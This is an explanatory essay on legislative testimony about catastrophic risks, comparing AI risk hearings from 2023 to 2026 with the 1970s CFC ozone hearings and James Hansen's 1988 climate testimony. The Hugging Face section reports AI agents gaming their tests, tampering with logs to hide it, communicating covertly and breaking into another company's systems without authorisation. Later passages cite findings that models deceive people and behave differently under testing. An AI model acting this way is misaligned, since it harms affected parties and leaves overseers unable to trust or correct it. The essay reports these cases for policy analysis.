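# Testimony on ozone, climate, pandemics and other catastrophic risks as precedent for AI risk testimony

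## How catastrophic forecasts reach legislators, and what AI witnesses have said

Testimony is the evidence that a witness gives to a legislative committee through a written statement, a spoken statement and answers to members' questions. When the subject is a possible catastrophe, legislators have to judge a harm that has mostly not happened yet, and the witnesses know far more about it than they do. Since 2023, researchers and company executives have told legislators in Washington, London and New York that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm. Some warn of misuse, such as using AI to help build biological weapons. Others warn of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human intentions.

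Scientists had brought comparable warnings to legislators for half a century before that, and most of those cases are now over. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their argument that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Hearings in Congress began that December. Congress commissioned a ten-year research programme on acid rain in 1980 and limited the sulphur emissions behind it in 1990. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the continents after a nuclear war, and committees took up this "nuclear winter" in 1984 and 1985. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. In March 1993 astronomers made the case to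 a House subcommittee for a systematic search for dangerous asteroids. In the spring of 1996 Congress began hearings on the Year 2000 problem (Y2K), in which computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Health officials warned Congress about pandemic influenza in 2005, and about COVID-19 from early 2020.

### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, committee and subcommittee chairs, who belong to the majority party, decide which hearings to hold and invite most of the witnesses. The minority can normally name at least one. Witnesses can decline an invitation. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, declined to appear at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to the subcommittee's chairman, cited in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Committees can issue subpoenas, but in practice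 the majority controls that power too. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but on their own they could only write a letter. Only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make the executives testify, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Witnesses file a written statement in advance and then speak for about five minutes. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains only the five-minute talk; the full written testimony is on the committee's website. After the statements, members of the two parties alternate asking questions, usually for five minutes each, so a difficult technical point may get only one exchange. Members can send more questions in writing afterwards, and the answers become part of the record. Knowingly lying to a committee about a material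 fact is a crime even if the witness is not under oath.

The published record of a hearing often matters more than its audience. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) lists two senators as present when a subcommittee took evidence on AI and cyber operations on 25 March 2025. The Government Publishing Office has since issued the official record of that hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025), so anyone can now hold the witnesses to what they said.

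A select committee of the British House of Commons examines the spending, administration and policy of a government department. For each inquiry, it chooses a subject, normally invites written evidence from anyone, and questions witnesses in panels, usually without the prepared speeches and timed turns used in Congress. Clerks number the questions in the transcript. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) is a December session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. Questions 45 to 52 are the exchange with the academics Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy.

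The numbering links what a witness said to what the committee concludes. A select committee ends an inquiry, or a stage of one, with a report containing recommendations, and the government customarily replies within two months. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks. A footnote to that sentence cites four places in the oral evidence. A British witness's claim may thus reappear as a committee's finding, whereas an American hearing need not lead to anything beyond its own transcript.

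### The AI record from 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Blumenthal, who had jobs in mind, asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then remarked that Altman still hadn't told the senators what he feared most. Altman replied with what became the hearing's best-known line, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He gave no date or probability. He came closest to describing how it could go wrong when he proposed a licensing agency, which might test whether a model could copy itself and escape. Marcus worried about nearer-term problems, namely false information, manipulation and unreliable advice, and he wanted a safety review before wide release, similar to drug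 approval.

The witnesses who appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023 were more specific. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told senators that some steps in making a biological weapon still required expertise that could not be found in textbooks or through search engines. Extrapolating from current systems, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in the missing steps within two to three years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades. The short end of that range worried him because governments would need longer to prepare. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, offered more of an argument than a forecast. He said that nobody knows how to keep power permanently over systems more capable than people, and that developers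 should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. Amodei's claim is the easiest to check because he named a capability and a period, which ended in July 2026, but the absence of an attack does not refute it because he claimed only that there was a risk.

Much of the Senate's work that autumn was then done in private. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums", and the Senate has released no comprehensive public record of them, as Hickok and Rotenberg complained in an opinion piece of November 2026. They also claimed that secrecy helped cause the bills that followed to fail, but this is hard to test, and both are advocates who had objected to the format at the time. Without a comprehensive record, nobody can now compare what the executives told senators at the forums with what happened later.

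When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race", competition with China had replaced catastrophe as the main subject. He called proposals to make developers vet systems before release "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*).

Legislators were the first to raise the older worry again. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the experts whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Three months later, witnesses had an actual incident to discuss.

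### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs and reach other computers, taking many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI had not ordered the intrusion and did not know about it while it was happening.

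Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigated the affair, gave the fullest figures in testimony. Liu reports him as saying that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days covering this up, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

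Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave more detail at a Capitol Hill panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panel*. He said the agents used a software package manager, a tool for installing programs, as their message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, and went to Hugging Face for information about how OpenAI was scoring them. According to Mehta, this happened during a training run between May and July, whereas Painter described an evaluation. Mehta also said that Hugging Face repelled the attack. This is slightly at odds with Painter's statement that the agents compromised the company, though both could be true if Hugging Face was breached and then drove the agents out.

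The incident gave witnesses an observed case of agents working together outside their assigned task and concealing it. Earlier witnesses could only extrapolate to such behaviour. However, the damage was limited and people regained control, so a witness warning of catastrophe still has to argue that more capable systems would do the same and that nobody would stop them in time.

### The hearings of autumn 2026

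Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach, were to speak for an hour. Nobody from the large AI companies was listed. Like Schumer's forums, a private briefing leaves no public transcript. A week later, Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, made a milder case for oversight to a House panel. She cited simulations in which ordinary deployments of agents escalated into crises, according to *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026).

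The public hearing on 30 September was titled "Rogue AI". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it for a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. The five witnesses made quite different kinds of claims.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, made the boldest forecast. He told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) and plan to reach it by automating AI research. He thought that could happen "any year now", and put the chance at about even by the end of 2028. People would then supervise the AI systems doing the development much as a board supervises a company, relying on explanations those systems had written. He feared that if something like the Hugging Face incident recurs in a year or two with far more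 capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late". Kokotajlo presented these statements as guesses and fears, but he concluded without qualification that handing AI development over to AI is "a recipe for disaster".

Painter mostly reported what his organisation had found. He testified that agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that they act so fast and in such volume that humans often cannot supervise them in detail, which leaves companies using AI to monitor AI. He made a modest request for more public disclosure of capabilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made no forecast but argued that criminal statutes built on human intent fit autonomous systems badly. He said Congress should consider strict liability, which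 requires no proof of fault, where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, both reported current findings, as Painter had, and made forecasts, as Kokotajlo had. He said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people and that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years. When a senator asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form that humans could not clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. The fifth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, was more restrained. He said AI is not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial systems but makes the known ones faster and easier. He gave the example of an attacker who, with AI help, tried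 thousands of password combinations on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Senators disagreed more about the downsides of acting on the danger than about the danger itself. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, expected that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would allow rogue agents in its own economy. Krishnan reported that the session ended without agreement on next steps.

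On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing. The council has no say over national policy, but it was considering bills on whistleblowers and on a city-run "kill switch". Unlike the senators, it also used subpoenas. Its speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing*, 2026). Company representatives testified under oath. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

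Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, gave the council the starkest forecast in the public record. He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control to AI on the current path, and added that this "could" end in extinction, without giving a probability for extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that the country was building itself an adversary in "misaligned" AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Menin then asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, who heads policy development at OpenAI, replied that she did not know and that it hardly mattered whether the figure was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dugan, who covered the hearing for the *Wall Street Journal*, described the exchanges as often tense.

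Eight days later the subject reached the House of Commons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had asked four companies for written answers before they appeared, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. Former employees spoke first, the companies answered them the same afternoon, and officials came last. Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high". Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but said the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. Kokotajlo had by then testified to three legislatures in two weeks, so counting transcripts can overstate the number of independent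 witnesses.

After the session, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's report followed on 18 November and named ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of a legal power to examine models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt deployment. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to MPs from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Its experts believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*).

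The next prominent AI witness in Washington testified about export controls rather than catastrophic risk. On 3 December senators questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about how his company's chips were reaching China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). More testimony on catastrophic risk is likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January and have promised a long list of investigations. Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings on AI safety after federal auditors got four popular chatbots to produce material useful for planning terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

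### When a precedent transfers

Witnesses and legislators reach readily for comparisons with earlier dangers. Whether a comparison carries any weight depends on at least five questions.

1. **Is the causal mechanism established?** A warning is stronger when independent researchers have observed each step from cause to harm, or derived it from tested theory. With AI, investigators have seen agents leave their task and hide the fact. The step from there to a permanent loss of control is an inference, and Kokotajlo himself told senators that the science of aligning AI with human intentions is closer to psychology than to engineering.
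2. **Can harm be measured before it is irreversible?** Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots", which assumes that small failures come before large ones and that people will notice them. Kokotajlo disputes the second part. Models increasingly recognise when they are under test, and if they behave well for that reason, good test results tell the tester very little.
3. **Can outsiders check the data?** METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises, by Kokotajlo's account. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.
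4. **Is there an affordable remedy?** Legislators act more easily when a substitute exists or when the cost is small and predictable. Kokotajlo proposed that the leading companies cut the share of their computing power that goes into AI research from about half to, for example, a tenth. What that would cost, and whether China would profit from it, is what Ernst and Gallego were arguing about.
5. **How long is the interval between warning and harm?** Congress took ten years to get from commissioning research on acid rain to limiting the emissions. Kokotajlo's even odds on automated AI research fall due little more than two years after he spoke, and although automation is not itself the harm, he expects it to make the harm much harder to prevent.

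In November 2026 Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, compared AI to the climate, telling an interviewer, "You can't just address it in one country or one region" (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). He has a point about the remedy. A country that restrains its own companies bears the cost at once, while other countries' emissions or AI models continue to add to the danger. But the comparison fails on access to data. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958 and published the results, and any laboratory with the right instrument can repeat the measurement elsewhere. The logs of a training run sit on a company's own servers, and outsiders need the company's permission to read them.

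## The CFC hearings of 1974 to 1977: regulating on a theory

The CFC warning is the oldest of these cases. When American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in March 1978, nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone and traced it to CFCs. The regulators relied on a chemical theory and computer models built from it, and the scientific body that endorsed the theory had advised them to wait.

### From spray can to stratosphere

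Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins between 8 and 16 kilometres up, where it absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. In January 1972 Rowland heard that the British scientist James Lovelock had found a CFC in the air of both hemispheres. Rowland wondered what would happen to it, and in 1973 Molina, who had just joined his research group, began working on the question.

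Most gases leave the lower atmosphere because sunlight breaks them up, rain dissolves them or other chemicals oxidise them. Molina soon established that none of this happens to CFCs, as he and Rowland recalled in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001). CFCs are transparent, insoluble in water and almost completely unreactive, which is also why manufacturers liked them. They therefore drift for decades until they reach the middle of the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light has enough energy to break off a chlorine atom. Rowland and Molina calculated that this would take an average of about 50 years for one of the two main CFCs and about 100 for the other.

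The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving chlorine monoxide and a molecule of ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine to react again. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a tiny amount of it can destroy a great deal of ozone. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, gave a figure of about 1,000 ozone molecules destroyed before the chlorine atom ends up in hydrogen chloride and sinks towards the ground. Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had worked out the same chain some months before Molina and Rowland, but they were considering chlorine from volcanoes and the space shuttle.

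Laboratory experiments supported the chemistry in 1974. Ultraviolet light frees chlorine from CFCs, and free chlorine destroys ozone catalytically. Lovelock's measurements showed that CFCs were building up in the lower atmosphere, but there was almost no data from the stratosphere. Rowland remarked that the literature contained no measurement of any chlorine compound there. Balloon and aircraft measurements filled part of this gap within a year. Lubkin reported that CFC concentrations fell with height much as the theory predicted, and that hydrogen chloride increased with height, as expected if something in the stratosphere was releasing chlorine. But nobody had detected chlorine atoms or chlorine monoxide there, the two substances that were supposed to destroy the ozone.

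### What the witnesses projected

Congress took up the theory less than six months after *Nature* published it. The House Subcommittee on Public Health and Environment, chaired by Paul Rogers of Florida, held hearings on two bills on 11 and 12 December 1974 and published the record as *Fluorocarbons* (1974). Rowland recalled that for about two years he, Molina and Cicerone were the ones who testified on the theory to Congress and state legislatures.

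Projections that winter varied widely. Rowland had told the press in September that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. Michael McElroy of Harvard University expected the same loss within 15 years, and with it a 20 per cent rise in skin cancer. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the physicist Donald Hunten, who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel, thought that even a complete ban by 1978 would leave ozone 3 per cent lower in 1990. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had cited such findings in November 1974 when it petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC sprays immediately. Neither of the official assessments that followed adopted McElroy's timetable, which was by far the fastest.

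A second House subcommittee took evidence from May to July 1975. Its record, the House Science and Technology Committee's *Inadvertent modification of upper atmosphere* (1975), runs to 479 pages. The Senate held its main sessions that September. When its subcommittee on the upper atmosphere met again in February and March 1976, witnesses discussed the effects of ozone loss on climate and living things, and NASA's research plans, according to an abstract of the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee's *Stratospheric ozone research and effects* (1976). Senators Dale Bumpers and Pete Domenici held nine hearings during those two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 profile of Rowland.

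The manufacturers called the theory "purely speculative" and suggested that volcanoes and other natural forces probably explained any loss of ozone. In a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but said there was no experimental evidence that CFCs had depleted ozone. It added that no significant effect would occur during the three years needed to settle the matter. Others argued that ozone varies so much naturally that a small extra change hardly mattered. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, replied that people try to prevent car accidents even though they cause only a small share of deaths.

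### The task force's two conditions

DuPont was right that nobody had observed any damage. In June, the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), a group from about a dozen agencies, explained why this was a poor reason to wait. Its best estimate was that CFCs had already reduced average ozone by 0.5 to 1 per cent, and that continued releases at the 1972 rate would eventually reduce it by about 7 per cent. Because ozone at middle latitudes varies by a quarter between seasons, the average would have to fall by 5 to 10 per cent, and stay down for several years, before anyone could confidently attribute the change to human activity. Waiting for an observed loss therefore meant waiting until roughly all of the predicted damage had happened. Ozone would then keep falling for another decade or so even if all releases stopped, and might need a century to recover.

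The task force also questioned whether the risk was fair, since many of the people who would bear it decades later were not the people using the sprays. It warned against reacting to "relatively unsupported hypotheses", but thought a well-founded theory with experimental support might be enough to act on.

Several groups had independently calculated the ozone loss, and their results agreed within a factor of two. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups relied on much the same laboratory measurements of how fast the chemicals react, and an error in those measurements could skew all their results. The task force noted that the results agreed more closely than the uncertainty of each calculation would suggest. New measurements had already raised the predicted loss by a factor of about 1.4 and then cut it by about half.

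The recommendation was that the government confine the two main CFCs to closed systems and the servicing of existing refrigerators and air conditioners, unless new evidence removed the cause for concern. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep releasing them. But agencies were to start writing rules only if the National Academy of Sciences, which was conducting its own study, confirmed the assessment. Restrictions could then begin in January 1978.

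Industry complained that the task force had prejudged the question, and argued that CFCs should be considered innocent until proven guilty. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, objected instead to making action depend on the academy's study, which was only a review of the literature, like the task force's. He suspected that this condition was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that wanted proof of harm.

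In June 1975, without waiting for the academy, Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in aerosol sprays, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. But a month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down the NRDC's request for a ban, citing a lack of evidence.

### The academy says yes, but wait

The academy's report was almost ready in April 1976 when Rowland and Molina themselves found a problem with the calculations. They had assumed that chlorine nitrate, a compound of chlorine monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, was too scarce in the stratosphere to matter, but they then made some and found that it probably lasted long enough to affect the result. The academy withdrew its report and spent about six months revising it. This episode seems to weaken Schulz's objection, because the delay gave the academy time to address a gap in the chemistry that the task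 force had not known about.

The National Academy of Sciences published two volumes on 13 September 1976, and Rowland liked to say that one said "yes" and the other "but". The first predicted that constant CFC releases at the 1973 rate would eventually reduce ozone by about 7 per cent, give or take a factor of three, with half the loss occurring in roughly 50 years. This was close to what Rowland and Molina had predicted. The second volume, on how to respond, concluded that selective regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but it recommended against immediate regulation and allowed up to two years for better measurements (Kaufman, 1977, *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences*).

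The academy had calculated that if the world halved its releases in 1979 instead of 1977, ozone at any later date would differ by at most a sixth of 1 per cent. The magazine Resources reported the estimated effect on health as perhaps fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later. The calculation supported DuPont's claim that a short delay would do little harm, but it did not support extending the delay repeatedly.

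Federal agencies started work within weeks anyway. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban on CFCs in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a phase-out in pesticides. On 24 November the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted the petition it had refused sixteen months before. Nobody had observed a loss of ozone in the meantime, but the academy had endorsed the theory.

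In his *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1976), Russell Train, the head of the EPA, said agencies had to start at once to finish within the academy's two years, because federal rules take so long to write. The academy had meant the two years as a limit on waiting for evidence, but Train treated them as a deadline for the final rule. The difference mattered little in practice, because the ban followed eighteen months after the academy's reports and the agencies could have dropped it if new measurements had refuted the theory.

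### Writing the burden of proof into law

In 1975 it was also doubtful that the courts would uphold a rule based on prediction. Schulz described a case in which the EPA had limited lead in petrol because of the harm it might do. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the limits down, holding that only past harm could convincingly prove potential harm. No rule to protect the ozone layer could have passed such a test, since there was no past harm to point to. The full court overruled the panel in March 1976.

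In August 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that the EPA could regulate threats to stratospheric ozone without showing that damage had occurred. The amendment required the EPA to propose controls on any substance or activity that its administrator judged might reasonably be expected to affect the stratosphere, if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The administrator had to consider feasibility and cost. Opponents could still dispute whether a danger was reasonable to anticipate, but it was no longer enough to point out that ozone had not yet declined.

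The spray-can ban rested on other laws. The task force had found that no federal agency could control CFCs in car air conditioners, industrial refrigeration or foam, and had urged Congress to pass a general law on toxic substances. Congress passed one in October 1976. The EPA used that law for the ban of 17 March 1978, and the FDA used its powers over drugs and cosmetics. EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* describes the ban as a joint effort by the two agencies and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The ban covered nearly all aerosols, exempting uses the agencies considered essential, such as certain medical inhalers.

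### Why the spray can went first

The legal standard allowed regulators to act without observed damage, and restricting CFCs in spray cans required little sacrifice. About half of American CFC production went into aerosols, and more than 90 per cent of that went into personal products such as hair spray and deodorant. Shoppers could already buy deodorant in sticks, and 40 to 50 per cent of aerosols used other propellants. The substitutes had drawbacks, since hydrocarbon propellants burn easily and hand pumps spray less evenly, but nobody's health depended on the difference.

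Industry estimated that more than a million jobs were associated with CFCs. Only about 4,000 of these were in making the gases, and the task force thought that any likely restriction would do little harm to people who sold refrigerators and air conditioners. Consumers were also cutting back before regulators required it. World releases of CFCs fell by about 15 per cent from 1974 to 1975, and all of the fall was in the United States. Train expected that restricting non-essential aerosols would cut American demand to less than half its 1975 level.

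Spray cans were also politically useful because they drew press attention. Molina remarked that the original paper had concerned an invisible gas that threatened an invisible layer protecting people from invisible rays, and newspapers unsurprisingly ignored it at first. They became interested once they could tell readers that the spray cans in their bathrooms were polluting the planet.

The predicted harm, skin cancer, was just as familiar. The task force estimated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would let in about 2 per cent more of the damaging ultraviolet light and eventually cause about 6,000 more cases a year (range 2,100 to 15,000) of the common, rarely fatal skin cancers in the United States. Multiplying by seven gives about 42,000 more cases a year for a 7 per cent loss. The task force called the link between sunlight and these cancers "persuasive, although not absolutely conclusive".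 The cancers' incidence doubles with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude towards the equator, and ultraviolet light causes skin cancer in laboratory animals. The task force could give no such figures for crops or climate, so without skin cancer the witnesses would have had a much vaguer danger to describe.

### What the ban left alone

Production fell briefly after 1978 and then began to rise again, because the ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, insulation or solvents. According to figures from the magazine *Discover*, quoted in The Parrot and the Igloo Notes' *The Undoing II*, aerosols used 470,000 tons of CFCs in 1976 and about half as much in 1985, while other uses grew from 350,000 to 540,000 tons. Total use therefore fell by only about 5 per cent in nine years.

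These other uses were harder to restrict. Industry knew of no suitable replacement for the two main CFCs in most refrigeration, and households could not give up refrigerators as easily as hair spray. The EPA had planned to examine these uses by June 1978, but no comparable ban followed. The writer Paul Brodeur observed that public concern practically vanished once the aerosol ban was law, because most Americans thought the danger was over. Most European countries and Japan had been more cautious about restricting CFCs from the start. Train had suggested an international convention in 1976, but one did not reach the Senate until September 1985, when Reagan (1985) recommended ratification. By then, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

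Frontier AI has no use that legislators could ban first to similar effect. A ton of CFCs did much the same harm whether it came from deodorants or hospital refrigerators, so banning a trivial use reduced the danger roughly in proportion to the tonnage. The danger that AI witnesses describe depends mainly on how capable the best systems are, and banning AI-written greeting cards would not make those systems less capable. Congress also cannot easily ban dangerous abilities while keeping useful ones, because an agent that can work for days on one company's software has many of the skills needed to break into another's. Kokotajlo's proposal to shrink the share of computing power that goes into AI research does single out one use, but the companies' plans depend on that use.

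The 1977 legal standard would be easier to borrow. A legislature could tell a regulator to act on AI dangers the regulator can reasonably anticipate, without waiting for a catastrophe. The regulator would still have to persuade a court that it was reasonable to anticipate them. In 1977 the EPA could point to laboratory chemistry, measurements from balloons and an estimate of how many cancer cases each per cent of ozone loss would cause, while the AI witnesses of 2026 had the Hugging Face incident and their own forecasts.

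## How witnesses state confidence: James Hansen in 1988

The witnesses at the CFC hearings predicted a loss of ozone that nobody had yet observed, but James Hansen testified that global warming had already begun and that thermometer records showed it. Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, spoke to the Senate energy committee on 23 June 1988, during a heat wave and a severe drought. He made several claims that afternoon, with different degrees of confidence. People mostly remember the figure of 99 per cent, which reporters, colleagues and even later defenders have attached to a claim for which Hansen gave no number.

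### What he claimed

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told senators that by 1987 the world was almost 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980. He said the probability of a chance warming of that size was about 1 per cent, so he could call it a real trend "with 99 percent confidence".

The calculation behind this uses the standard deviation of natural fluctuations in global temperature (the typical distance of a single year from its thirty-year average). Hansen (2021) puts it at 0.13°C in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs.

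0.4°C ÷ 0.13°C ≈ 3.1

If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, they fall at least 2.6 standard deviations (here 0.34°C) above or below the average about 1 per cent of the time. At 3.1 standard deviations the chance is only about 0.2 per cent, so Hansen had rounded cautiously.

The calculation may still overstate the case. The 0.13°C measures how much temperatures vary from year to year, but the oceans can also warm or cool the surface slowly over decades, and this natural drift would make a string of warm years more likely than the bell curve implies. Estimates of such drift were poor in 1988. Also, even if chance alone would produce such a warming once in a hundred times, the probability that chance produced this one is not necessarily 1 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible a real warming was beforehand. Hansen had good grounds for thinking it plausible, because both simple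 models and his own predicted that the measured rise in greenhouse gases would warm the planet by almost 0.2°C a decade. He later wrote that he had meant his confidence phrases as a layperson would understand them.

Hansen claimed only "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was causing the warming. The observed warming was about as large as his model predicted, and its pattern also seemed to match. The stratosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. The warming also seemed greater over land than over the open ocean, at high latitudes than at low ones, and in winter than in summer. But Hansen told the senators that in all these respects the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge", and that other factors were affecting the climate too. Climate scientists distinguish detection, which means showing that a change exceeds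 natural variation, from attribution, which means showing what caused it, and the 1 per cent figure applies only to detection.

Hansen also said that the odds of hot summers were rising. He defined a hot summer as one as warm as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, which made the probability in that period 33 per cent. In his model, it rose to between 55 and 70 per cent in Washington by the 1990s, and he interpolated 40 to 60 per cent for the late 1980s. These projections hold only if the model is right and greenhouse gases grow as assumed. He explained the idea on a Sunday television programme that week with two large dice. The die for the old climate had two red faces for hot summers, and the die for the end of the century had four.

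Hansen also told the senators that his model tended to produce extra heat in the Southeast and Midwest, apparently because the Atlantic off the east coast warmed more slowly than the land. He concluded that the greenhouse effect made heat waves and droughts there more likely, but that nobody could blame a specific drought on it. A colleague had suggested the Atlantic explanation, with caveats, over coffee that morning. Hansen later said he should not have mentioned it, because the model was too coarse for regional detail and did not simulate changes in ocean currents. Decades later, models that simulated those changes showed the water off the east coast warming faster than average.

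### How the 99 per cent moved

Philip Shabecoff wrote in the next day's New York Times that Hansen was 99 per cent certain that a build-up of carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused the warming (reproduced in Nelson, *NY Times, 1988*, 2013). The original Associated Press report, reprinted in *AP Was There* (2018), made the same change, giving Hansen only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in blaming man-made gases. Further down, the Times quoted his actual words about a "high degree of confidence" in the cause (copied on the free-market energy blog MasterResource), so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference.

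Hansen had made it easy to mistake 99 per cent confidence that the warming was not due to chance for 99 per cent confidence that the greenhouse effect had caused it. He argued that because an accidental warming of this size was so unlikely, its agreement with the expected greenhouse effect was "of considerable significance", and he mentioned only that one cause. Ruling out chance still left the sun and volcanoes as possible causes, which Hansen had to exclude on other evidence. Satellite measurements suggested that changes in the sun were small, and the cooling after volcanic eruptions lasted only a few years.

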